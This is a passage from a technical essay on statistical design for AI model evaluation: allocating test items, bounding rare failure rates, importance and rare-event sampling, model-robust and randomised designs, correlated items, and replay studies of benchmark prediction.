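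A worst-case design needs only a range of possible failure rates for each group. If nothing is known about any group, every variance σ_h² could be as large as ¼, and proportional allocation has the smallest worst-case variance. If the evaluator can set upper limits below 50%, the best worst-case design is Neyman allocation at those limits. With limits of 2%, 10% and 50% for the three groups, this design assigns them 246, 99 and 55 items and has a true standard error of 0.58 percentage points.

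Under standardised maximin, another worst-case criterion, the best design is the one whose lowest efficiency over the range is highest. When the routine rate is between 0.01% and 0.5% and the other two rates are known, this design is at least 86% efficient.

| Design | Items (routine, difficult, adversarial) | Standard error if routine rate is 0.01% | Standard error if routine rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
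| Guess of 0.01% | 50, 206, 144 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Same guess, minimum of half the proportional share | 160, 141, 99 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Equal prior on 0.01% and 0.5% | 168, 136, 96 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Standardised maximin | 126, 161, 113 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Smallest worst-case variance in the range | 201, 117, 82 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Proportional | 320, 60, 20 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The middle four designs avoid the large error in the top row, and they add at most 0.08 points of error if the low guess is right. This protection requires a prior, range or minimum share that allows for the higher rate.

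Designing for a narrow prior gives much the same result as designing for a single guess. Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, compared the best design for a guess, called locally D-optimal, with the best design for a prior, using a logistic model with one feature. Under three narrow priors centred on the guess, the locally D-optimal design was more than 99.99% as efficient as the best design for the prior. Under three much wider priors, it was 93% to 94% as efficient, and the best design used three points instead of two. These losses are small partly because a D-optimal design with as many points as coefficients always gives each point an equal share of the observations. Neyman allocation uses shares that change with the guessed rates, so these results don't show that it is similarly robust.

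### Updating in stages

The evaluator can also revise the shares several times as results arrive. Suppose the first 100 items are 34 routine, 33 difficult and 33 adversarial prompts, and they produce 0, 2 and 10 failures. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each group keeps every estimated variance above zero. The estimated rates become 2.8%, 8.6% and 31.4%, and the Neyman formula gives final totals of 267, 86 and 47 items. This design has a standard error of 0.60 points. Further updates would usually bring the shares closer to the best ones as the estimate for routine prompts improves.

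Each update must wait for the marks from the previous stage, which can be slow if people do the marking. Pooling all the results can also introduce bias. Suppose a group's true failure rate is 5% and the evaluator starts with 20 items, then adds 20 more if none fail and 180 more if any do. The pooled failure rate averages 4.3%, because a first stage that happens to have no failures keeps a large weight in the final average. Fixing each stage's weight in advance removes this bias, provided every group gets new items in every stage.

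Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues reviewed local, Bayesian and sequential designs in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* and concluded that they are only partial solutions that work in special cases.

### When no test fails

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

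If a model passes all 400 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

The bound assumes that prompts are drawn at random from the target distribution and that every response is marked correctly. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 1.5%. Running 40 prompts ten times each does not count as 400 independent tests, because a prompt that always fails may not be among the 40.

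Neyman allocation is a poor choice if the evaluator expects no failures. With n_h items in group h and no failures in any group, the upper bound for the overall failure rate is about 3 times the largest value of W_h/n_h. Proportional allocation minimizes this bound, at 3/n, which is 0.75% for 400 items. The earlier Neyman design, with 201, 117 and 82 items, would give a bound of 1.2%, and the design with only 50 routine items would give 4.7%.

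### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws risky inputs more often than they occur in use and corrects for this in the estimate. The evaluator draws each input x with probability q(x), where q is called the *proposal distribution*, then multiplies each mark by w(x)/q(x) and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased if q(x) is positive wherever w(x)p(x) is.

A mark y is 0 or 1, so the average of y² for input x is p(x). If P is the overall failure rate, the variance of the estimate is

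(1/n)[Σ w(x)²p(x)/q(x) − P²].

Because the probabilities q(x) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ w(x)²p(x)/q(x) ≥ (Σ w(x)√p(x))²,

with equality when q(x) is proportional to w(x)√p(x). This is the best proposal. It resembles Neyman allocation, with √p(x) in place of √(p(x)(1 − p(x))), because the number of draws from each group is now random too. If the model always gives the same result on the same input, p(x) is 0 or 1 and the best proposal draws only inputs that fail, in proportion to their target weights. Every weighted mark then equals P and the variance is zero. To build this proposal, however, the evaluator would have to know which inputs fail.

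A proposal that misses some failures can be worse than random sampling. Suppose two unusual kinds of prompt, A and B, each make up 1% of use and fail 5% of the time, and nothing else fails, so the overall failure rate is 0.1%. The evaluator knows about A but not B, and the proposal draws A 99% of the time and B 0.01% of the time.

With 400 draws, there is a 96% chance that B never appears. The estimate then centres on 0.05%, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of about 0.01 percentage points. If a B prompt does appear and fail, its weight of 100 adds 25 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, but its true standard error is 1.1 percentage points, about seven times that of a simple random sample. If the proposal gave B zero probability, the estimate would always miss half the failures, and the results would not show the error.

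Drawing half the items from the target distribution limits this risk in the same way as a minimum share does. No weight can then exceed 2, and when failures are rare, the variance is at most about twice that of simple random sampling. In the example, the standard error falls to 0.16 points, about the same as for a simple random sample, so knowing A improves the estimate almost not at all while B is unknown.

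### Rare responses and rare prompts

A model with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 might fail once in 100,000 runs on every prompt, or it might always fail on one prompt in 100,000. In the first case, repeated runs of any prompt can reveal a failure, but in the second, finding one requires trying new prompts.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare responses to a fixed prompt. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies texts in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping increases its variance.

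They tested the method on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, the reference probability was 1.24 in 100,000, and each run of the experiment used 14,336 samples. The best grouping was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation across 40 runs was larger than the probability. Doubling the efficiency helps, but an evaluator would still need far more than a few hundred samples to measure such a probability.

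Liu and colleagues also showed that proposal-based methods can underestimate the failure probability when the proposal no longer covers all the failures. They set up two such methods for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the samples with a lower threshold that counted more stories as failures. The two methods underestimated the new probability by 58% and 61%. Weighted ensemble sampling had errors of 1% to 14%, depending on the grouping, because it always generates text from the original model.

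In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for transformers with one, two and four layers and probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They computed the reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that produced the token, so it returned an estimate of zero.

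Their own method searches over the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) instead of over texts. It splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates variations of them. The estimate is model-based because the variations come from a distribution fitted to real activations, and a poor fit caused some severe underestimates.

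The new method usually beat an earlier activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The earlier method did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of error matters more before choosing a method.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a similar series of steps without access to the tested model's internals. They generated prompts from random numbers using another language model's vocabulary, then concentrated on prompts that produced increasingly long or repetitive responses. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations for 10 open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By comparison, 200 direct tests without a failure give an upper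 bound of 1.5% on the failure rate. The probabilities are for the artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues state that they are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

In 2025, Jones and colleagues published a forecasting method that combines the two kinds of rarity. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method uses the probability that each prompt produces a given behaviour over repeated runs. It then applies extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the risk at deployment scale from a smaller set of prompts. The forecast assumes that the pattern among the riskiest sampled prompts continues among untested prompts.

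## What theory says when the assumed model is wrong

If the features predict failure only roughly, estimates from the classical designs have bias as well as noise. More tests do not reduce the bias, and its size depends on how the design distributes tests among the items.

### Box and Draper's argument

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, considered an experimenter who fits a straight line when the true curve is quadratic. They split the average squared error of the fitted line into variance error, which comes from noise, and bias error, which comes from the line's failure to follow the curve. Suppose difficulty x runs from −1 to 1, the design is symmetric around 0, and c is the average of x² under the design's weights. With n tests and noise variance σ², the average squared error, in units of σ²/n, is

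1 + 1/(3c) + α²[(c − ⅓)² + 4/45],

where α is the coefficient of x² divided by σ/√n. The first two terms are the variance, which falls as the design spreads outwards. The last term is the bias, which is smallest at c = ⅓, the value for a design spread evenly over the range.

Box and Draper measure a design's spread by √c. The best spread is 0.58 if only bias matters, 0.62 if bias and variance contribute equally, and still only 0.72 if variance contributes four times as much as bias. If only variance matters, the points should be as far apart as possible. For a pool with difficulties from −1 to 1, that means putting half the tests at each end, which gives a spread of 1. When bias and variance contribute equally, the formula gives an error of 3.7 for the best design, 3.8 for an even spread and 12.1 for half the tests at each end. Box and Draper concluded that an experimenter who had to ignore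 either bias or variance might do better to ignore variance.

They also wanted a design to reveal when the model is wrong. A design with only two levels of difficulty cannot do this, because a straight line passes exactly through any two averages. In the earlier pool, easy, medium and hard items fail 2%, 4% and 30% of the time. With 100 items of each kind, the medium items would on average fall 12 percentage points below the midpoint of the other two, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the evaluator would very probably notice the curve.

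### Variance and worst-case bias

A true curve is rarely an exact polynomial. The statistician Douglas Wiens uses a more general framework in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, where the expected mark on item x is

f(x)′θ + ψ(x).

θ holds the coefficients that best fit the whole pool, and ψ(x) is the departure from that fit. The departures are therefore uncorrelated with the features over the pool (Σ f(x)ψ(x) = 0). The evaluator does not know ψ but assumes a limit on Σ ψ(x)². Every item has the same noise variance σ².

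Under a design ξ, the least-squares coefficients miss θ by M⁻¹b on average, where b = Σ ξ(x)f(x)ψ(x). With A = Σ f(x)f(x)′, the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over the pool, is

(σ²/n) tr(AM⁻¹) + b′M⁻¹AM⁻¹b + Σ ψ(x)².

The first term is the variance. The other two make up the squared bias, and neither contains n, so a larger budget does not reduce them unless the design changes.

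A *minimax* design has the smallest error under the worst ψ that the limit allows. Let VAR be tr(AM⁻¹), and let MAXBIAS be the largest squared bias when Σ ψ(x)² = 1. The minimax design minimises (1 − ν)VAR + νMAXBIAS, where ν, from 0 to 1, sets the importance of bias relative to variance. At ν = 0 this is the I-optimal design, which minimises variance alone. At ν = 1 it is the uniform design, which gives every item the same weight. With equal weights, b is proportional to Σ f(x)ψ(x), which is zero, so the departures do not bias the coefficients.

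An evaluator may find it easier to set a limit on bias than to choose ν. Wiens's theorem, from December 2025, shows that each minimax design has the smallest variance of any design whose worst-case bias is no larger than its own, and the smallest worst-case bias of any design whose variance is no larger. If another design had the same worst-case bias and less variance, its weighted sum would be smaller, and the first design would not be minimax. The evaluator can therefore try different values of ν until the worst-case bias is acceptable.

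### An example with 40 levels of difficulty

Wiens's straight-line example has 40 equally spaced levels of difficulty from −1 to 1. The I-optimal design puts half the tests at each end. Its VAR is 40 + Σx², or about 54, compared with 80 for the uniform design. However, its MAXBIAS is 20, compared with 1 for the uniform design.

The table also includes two simple mixtures of these designs, which are not minimax. The last column gives the largest possible bias in the overall failure rate if the departures have a root-mean-square size of 1 percentage point.

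| Design | VAR | MAXBIAS | Worst bias in overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ends only | 54 | 20 | 4.4 |
| Half at the ends, half spread evenly | 61 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| A quarter at the ends, the rest spread evenly | 67 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Uniform | 80 | 1 | 0 |

In the worst case for the two-ended design, the easiest and hardest items both fail 4.4 points more often than the best line predicts, and items at the other 38 levels fail 0.2 points less often. The design tests only the easiest and hardest levels, where the departures are largest.

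As in the earlier pool of easy, medium and hard items, all four designs estimate the overall failure rate equally precisely, here with variance σ²/n. If an evaluator wants only that rate, testing only the ends adds a risk of bias without improving precision.

The two-ended design's lower variance does have some value for predicting the failure rate at each level. With 400 tests and a noise variance of 0.09, which corresponds to a failure rate of 10%, this design has the smaller worst-case error only if the root-mean-square departure from the best line is below about 0.3 percentage points. The worst case may be too pessimistic, and if the departures follow no pattern, the threshold is about 1.5 points. In the pool with failure rates of 2%, 4% and 30%, the departure is 5.7 points.

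The test counts in designs of this kind also need careful rounding. Adams's method protects against higher variance, but *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* advises against it here because it often greatly increases the combined error. Wiens instead rounds all the counts up, then removes the tests that reduce that error least.

### Departures in a pool of test items

For test items, ψ(x) is the part of an AI model's failures that a prompt's topic, length or embedding doesn't explain. Two prompts about tax law may have the same length and similar embeddings, yet the model may fail one far more often than the other. ψ(x) also depends on the model being tested, so features that explained older models' failures may explain a stronger model's failures less well.

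Suppose the evaluator picks n items from a pool of N so that their average features match the pool's, then reports the share that fail. If the departures have root-mean-square size r, this share can miss the pool's failure rate by as much as

r√(N/n − 1)

on average over repeated runs. For 100 items from a pool of 1,000 and departures of 10 percentage points, the worst-case bias is 30 points. Matching the average features does nothing to reduce it, because the departures are uncorrelated with the features.

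If the evaluator instead draws the 100 items at random, the root-mean-square error from the same departures falls from 30 points to 0.95, a factor of √(N − 1), or about 32 here. This holds whatever pattern the departures follow. Noise and differences in the features still add to the total error.

### The case for random designs

*Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies with application to model-robust design* (Waite and Woods, 2020) gives a general argument for randomising. It defines a random design strategy as a probability distribution over whole lists of tests. The experimenter chooses the distribution, draws one list from it and runs those tests. A fixed design is the special case in which one list has probability 1, so allowing random strategies cannot weaken the best worst-case guarantee.

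Randomising can help even when the model is right. In one of their examples, the experimenter has three tests and fits a straight line over the levels −1, 0 and 1. Someone else will later ask for a prediction at one of these levels, but the experimenter does not know which. The best fixed design tests each level once and has a worst-case variance of 0.83σ². Testing one end twice and the other end once is worse, because the variance at the end with one test is σ². But if a coin toss decides which end gets two tests, the expected variance at either end is the average of σ²/2 and σ², which is 0.75σ².

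The guarantee applies to the expected loss, averaged over the draw and the noise, for every departure in the assumed class. An individual drawn list can still be poor. In a larger example with six tests, the drawn design had at least a 68% chance of a smaller loss than the best fixed design's worst-case loss, and at most a 12% chance of a larger one.

The guarantee also requires that the departures do not depend on the list drawn. Waite and Woods point out that an opponent who saw the list before choosing the departures would remove the whole advantage. A developer who trains a model on a published list of items is close to being such an opponent.

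Randomising matters most when features can take any value in a continuous range. The expected loss of a fixed list then has no upper limit, because departures from the assumed model could be large at the tested points and small everywhere else. Waite and Woods avoid this by shifting all the points of a good design by the same random amount. In *Jittering and Clustering*, Wiens (2024) instead draws points from small intervals. Taking one point from each interval worked better than drawing all the points independently from the same intervals. In a straight-line example with ten points, the theoretical minimax loss was 2.31, and independent draws from the minimax distribution had an average loss of 2.72.

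An evaluator should therefore fix the number of items in each group and draw at random within the group, rather than treat the optimal shares as probabilities and draw every item independently. Waite and Woods warn that independent draws can produce a list that cannot estimate all the coefficients. Independent draws also leave errors in the shares of order 1/√n, compared with 1/n for Adams's method.

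### Unequal probabilities and the choice of estimator

Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, argues that Box and Draper's preference for an even spread comes from their use of ordinary least squares. If the experimenter tests some levels more often than others, ordinary least squares finds the line that best fits the tested points rather than the whole range. Dividing each observation's weight by its sampling density corrects this, and the bias becomes negligible compared with the variance as the number of observations grows. The best random design then tests the ends more often than the middle. In Azriel's simulations with 50 observations and curved true functions, this design had 6% to 35% less error than uniform sampling.

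Neyman allocation with random draws inside each group uses the same correction when it weights each group's failure rate by that group's share of the target distribution.

Two papers find advantages for randomisation in other kinds of experiment. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) shows that an optimal way to measure the average effect of a treatment is to combine balanced random assignment with a nonlinear shrinkage estimator, which pulls estimates towards a central value. The procedure with the best worst-case performance can therefore be biased. *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026) simulates experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time. When the fitted model left out a time trend, switching in a regular cycle gave substantial bias, while random switching had about the same mean squared error as a series of coin tosses. Both kinds of design did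 well when the model was wrong about how long the treatment's effects lasted, so randomisation helps with some modelling errors more than others.

Most of this theory covers test items chosen before testing begins. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) notes that the classical robust methods do not apply to sequential assignment and proposes a design for that setting. An evaluator who chooses each item after seeing the scores on earlier items therefore cannot rely on the classical guarantees.

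### What randomising costs if the model is good

A random design is usually less precise than the optimal design if the model is right. Waite and Woods measured this loss of precision in an example with 12 tests, three factors and a quadratic model. When the model was right, their random designs typically had about 70% of the optimal design's efficiency, so they would need about 17 tests to match its precision with 12. When the truth departed from the model by up to the assumed limit, the bound on the root-mean-square prediction error was 34% higher than the optimal design's error when the model was right.

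An evaluator who wants an overall failure rate can often select items at random without losing precision. If items in a group share the same features, a random draw within the group is exactly as precise as any other choice under the assumed model. Random selection does lose precision when every item has its own embedding and the draw replaces a carefully optimised list. Keeping the optimised list and accepting the risk of bias then makes sense only with good evidence that departures from the assumed model are small for the AI model under test.

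### Dependence between items

The information from separate items adds up only if their marks are independent given the assumed model's parameters. This means that, given the predicted failure rates, a failure on one item does not change the chance of failure on another. Items that test the same skill often violate this assumption, because an AI model that lacks the skill may fail all of them.

Suppose every pair of marks has correlation ρ after this adjustment and each mark has variance σ². The variance of the average of n marks is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

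(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the results on any two items have correlation ρ, n items give only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, 400 items are equivalent to about 80 independent ones, and adding more items can never raise that number above 100. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error for 400 items is then 3.4 percentage points, instead of the 1.5 it would be if the items were independent.

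An informal 2026 estimate for Omni-MATH, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, put the average correlation between problems at about 0.0008 after allowing for each model's ability. At that value, 400 problems are worth about 300 independent ones, 1,000 are worth about 560, and no number is worth more than about 1,250. The estimate is rough because it treats every problem as equally informative and uses correlations across about 70 models in place of correlations for a single model. Other calculations gave values up to 0.0019, which would lower that limit to about 500. With 200 problems, the uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate, so a small test does not give a reliable estimate of the information lost.

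Wiens (2024), in *A Note on Minimax Robustness of Designs Against Correlated or Heteroscedastic Responses*, considers all noise covariance matrices up to some maximum size, measured by a matrix norm. The loss is largest when the observations are independent and all have the maximum variance. A design that is A-, D- or I-optimal for independent observations with equal variances is therefore also minimax over the whole set, which at first seems to make dependence harmless. Hu and Wiens (2026), in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models*, extend this kind of robustness to estimators that give less influence to outlying responses.

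These results concern the choice of design and do not reduce the error. For equally correlated marks, the set must allow variances up to σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is about five times σ² for 400 items and a correlation of 0.01. An evaluator who does not know which items are related can choose them as if they were independent, but still needs to allow for the correlation when calculating the standard error.

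An evaluator who knows which items are related can do better. If four questions about the same passage have pairwise correlations of 0.2, an estimate from 400 questions on 100 passages has 1.6 times the variance of one from 400 questions on 400 passages. The minimax result does not use this information because it covers every pattern of correlation.

Ignoring dependence is also less safe when the model is wrong. Wiens (2025), in *To ignore dependencies is perhaps not a sin*, shows that ordinary least squares remains minimax if the design gives equal weight to every point it uses, but often not for other designs. In his simulations, the penalty for using ordinary least squares was often small. For straight lines fitted to ten observations over 11 possible levels, with bias and variance equally important, the best alternative weighting reduced the average worst-case loss from 3.34 to 3.19.

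If the evaluator draws items independently at random, the usual standard error is correct for the failure rate on the pool itself, however similar the items in the pool are. The correlation between items does matter if the evaluator draws whole groups of related items, or if the claim extends to similar problems outside the pool, as generalized accuracy does.

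## Replay studies of model-based item selection

Replay studies can use existing results to estimate the error that results when an AI model's real failures depart from an assumed pattern. No theorem can show how large that departure is.

### How a replay study works

A replay study starts with a completed results table that has one row for each AI model and one column for each item. The researcher then takes four steps:

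1. Split the AI models into calibration models and tested models.
2. Use the calibration models' full results to estimate each item's difficulty, or to train some other predictor.
3. Choose a few items for each tested model and reveal only its marks on those items.
4. Predict the tested model's average over the full table and compare it with the true average.

Repeating this with many splits gives an average error for each method. Researchers can compare dozens of methods using one table because they don't have to run any model again.

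The main weakness is that most studies split the models at random, so the tested models come from the same population as the calibration models. An evaluator may instead need to test a new frontier model that is stronger than every model in the table. The theorems in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly treat the tested model and the reference models as independent draws from one distribution. Public tables also contain many closely related models. Most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a common source for these studies, are adaptations of a small set of base models.

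### Item response models and information

Many of these methods use the item response model introduced earlier, in which the probability of a correct answer is p = logistic(a(θ − b)), with ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a. The log-likelihood of one answer y, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to θ is a(y − p), and the variance of that derivative is the item's information, a²p(1 − p).

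No unbiased estimate of θ can have a variance below 1 divided by the total information from all the answers. An item gives the most information, a²/4, when the model has a 50% chance of passing it. With a = 1, 100 such items give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 for θ. If the chance is 98% instead, 100 items give a total of only 1.96 and a standard error of 0.71, so it takes about 13 of these easier items to give as much information as one item at 50%.

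After each answer, an adaptive test re-estimates θ and uses the formula to pick the unused item with the most information at the new value. Hofmann and colleagues replayed this procedure on training checkpoints of six language models, using item parameters fitted to 102 other models. They also excluded relatives of the six from the calibration, which is a stricter test than a random split. With ten items per benchmark, the adaptive test roughly halved the error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark, compared with a method that picks representative items by clustering. It also made scores fluctuate less from one checkpoint to the next, but neither result measures the error in an estimated failure rate.

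### Why informative items can miss rare failures

The fitted curves convert an estimate of θ into a failure rate for any item. Suppose a pool consists of routine items with a = 1, and the model fails 2% of them. The evaluator tests the model on 100 harder items that it passes half the time, which gives a standard error of 0.2 in θ. This translates into a standard error of 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.4 percentage points, in the routine failure rate. A random sample of 100 routine items would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so in theory the harder items give a more precise estimate of the routine failure rate.

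The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed curve, because the evaluator has tested no routine items. Suppose the model also fails 1% of all items for a reason unrelated to ability, such as a badly formatted answer. The true routine failure rate is then just under 3%. On the hard items, the failure rate rises only from 50% to 50.5%, so the curve predicts a routine rate of 2.04%. The evaluator will not notice the discrepancy, because the half-point rise is small compared with the 5-point standard error on the hard items. Reducing that standard error to half a point would take 10,000 hard items.

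An ability score can therefore be precise while the failure rate calculated from it is wrong by a third. The problem is worst for failures that have little to do with ability.

### The WILD study

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed replay study to use optimal design, reported in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. Their table, WILD, contains the scores of 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 datasets. They tested whether a new model's answers to a few items could predict its success rate on tasks it had never attempted.

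One factor explained almost 70% of the variance in the table, and two more were distinguishable from noise. Krumdick and colleagues therefore gave each AI model three abilities instead of one. The chance of success on an item is p = logistic(a(v′θ − b)), where θ is now a vector of abilities and the loading vector v gives how much the item depends on each. The first entry of v is always 1, so every item depends on general ability. One answer adds a²p(1 − p)vv′ to the information matrix for θ. This term has the same form as the contributions f(x)f(x)′ in a linear design.

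Let C be the current covariance matrix of the ability estimates. The predicted log-odds of success on an item have variance a²v′Cv, and summing this over all the items to be predicted gives tr(TC), with T = Σ a²vv′. Testing one more item lowers this sum by

a²p(1 − p)v′CTCv / (1 + a²p(1 − p)v′Cv).

This is the study's V-optimality score. The adaptive method picks the item with the highest score, records the mark, updates θ and C, and repeats.

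The score measures errors in log-odds, not in failure rates. It gives an error of 0.2 in the log-odds the same weight at any failure rate, although that error moves a rate of 50% by 5 points and a rate of 2% by only 0.4 points. Like I-optimality, the score also targets individual predictions rather than their average.

In each of 20 random splits, Krumdick and colleagues calibrated the items on 55 models and tested the other ten. The mean absolute error over 112 held-out tasks was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. A random sample of 16 items could not produce such predictions, because it would contain no items from most of the tasks. Using eight times as many items reduced the error by only about one point, which suggests that noise in the ability estimates was no longer the main source of error. Some of the remaining error comes from sampling noise in the true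 scores, since each was an average over 128 held-out items. At a success rate of 70%, such an average has a standard error of about 4 points.

For a single task, with separate items from that task held out for scoring, the V-optimal method's advantage over simple averaging shrank quickly as the number of items grew. With 16 items, its error was 5.5 points, compared with 8.5 for simple averaging, which adjusted the tested model's average on the task towards the calibration models' average. With 128 items, the errors were 3.4 and 4.1 points.

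The largest saving came from accounting for the number of tokens each item uses. An average item in one table-reading task uses 60 times as many tokens as a question about world religions, so the researchers divided each item's score by the number of tokens that the calibration models had needed for it. This cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000, compared with almost 400,000 for random selection. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens worked badly, because many of them carried little information. The score-per-token method selected many short question-answering items and far fewer items from token-heavy mathematics tasks, so its predictions for mathematics depend more on the relationship between the two kinds of task staying the same.

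Two features of the study limit what it can show about frontier models. The random splits put a tested model's close relatives among the calibration models. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because of their cost and many settings. In a preliminary check on 16 tasks, Krumdick and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy for one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

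A detail in the appendix matters more when failures are rare. If all the calibration models passed an item, its difficulty can't be estimated, so the researchers dropped it from the fit and predicted that every tested model would pass it too. This works well on average. But if each of 55 models independently had a 1% chance of failing an item, there would be a 58% chance that none of them failed, and the method would then predict a failure rate of zero instead of 1%.

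### Choosing which models or benchmarks to run

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) also used optimal design in a replay study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, to choose which models to evaluate. They estimated the 98th percentile of benchmark accuracy as a function of training compute, using an S-shaped curve with four coefficients. Their I-optimal criterion minimises the average variance of the estimated curve over the range of compute, with an extra term that spreads the chosen models across the range. The design is locally optimal for an initial guess at the curve.

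Evaluating a subset of the models, at about 20% of the full cost, gave nearly the same curve as evaluating all of them, and 5% was enough on two of the six benchmarks. Each curve was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next, so this evidence does not rest on a random split. The curves describe the best accuracy that a population of models reaches, so an evaluator with one model to test cannot use the design.

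*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) selects whole benchmarks rather than single items. A new model is tested on the few chosen benchmarks, and a linear regression predicts its scores on the rest. One selection criterion, explained variance, minimises the total variance that the regression leaves unexplained, which is a Bayesian form of A-optimality. Another, facility location, maximises the sum of every benchmark's correlation with the most similar benchmark in the chosen set. Facility location is submodular, meaning that each addition helps less as the set grows. Adding the most helpful benchmark at each step therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

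Five of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen by facility location, explained 91.9% of the variance in held-out models' scores on the other subjects, compared with 89.0% for five random subjects. The advantage was larger when the budget allowed only one benchmark. On models released after the selection, facility location came first on two of three leaderboards and close to first on the third.

In a sparser table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no method was significantly better than random choice. The estimated correlations implied that the five benchmarks chosen to explain the most variance would account for 76% of it, but they predicted held-out scores slightly worse than the earlier models' average did. A design can thus be close to optimal for an estimated correlation matrix and still be useless for predicting a new model's scores. Smola also withdrew an earlier recommendation to maximise mutual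 information, a measure of how much knowing the chosen scores reduces uncertainty about the others, because the comparison behind it had depended on how rounding errors broke a tie.

The table came from BenchPress, a project that predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. A later, larger version covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the scores filled in. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, found that two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. They also predicted scores for 27 new models, using only scores from before each model's release plus five of its own, and the median error was 4.8 points. It was 4.6 when they hid scores at random instead, so predicting forward in time added little error here. However, the five scores come from complete benchmarks, which may contain thousands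 of items. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that running a benchmark with a predictable score can still show where a model fails.

### Random items with a regression

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to careful item selection. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. The methods had to estimate each tested model's average over the whole benchmark from its answers to 50 items.

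They first split the models at random and used three quarters for calibration. The mean score on 50 random items missed the true score by 4.8 percentage points on average. The best earlier method, GP-IRT, reduced this error by 30%. It chooses representative items by clustering and combines the weighted average of the scores on them with the predictions of an item response model.

A much simpler method did better. It draws 50 items at random and fits a ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, to predict each calibration model's full score from its marks on those items. This cut the error for the tested models by 37%. Drawing 10,000 random sets and keeping the one that did best in cross-validation raised the reduction only to 42%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how marks on a few items relate to the full score, rather than from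 choosing the items carefully.

Benchmark redundancy probably explains part of this result. If a few abilities explain most of the differences between models, almost any 50 items will measure them, so an optimal design can't do much better.

### When the tested model is stronger

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt then repeated the comparison with the weakest 50% of models for calibration and the strongest 30% for testing. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

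| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Bias-corrected estimate | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression went from one of the best methods to one of the worst. Its error on stronger models barely fell when the number of items quadrupled, while the error of the plain average more than halved. An error that does not shrink as the sample grows is mostly bias. The regression was fitted only to low scores, and ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the scores it was fitted to. GP-IRT's error was much closer to that of the plain average, but no longer lower. Of the ten alternatives to the plain average, only the bias-corrected estimate was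 still better on average with 50 items.

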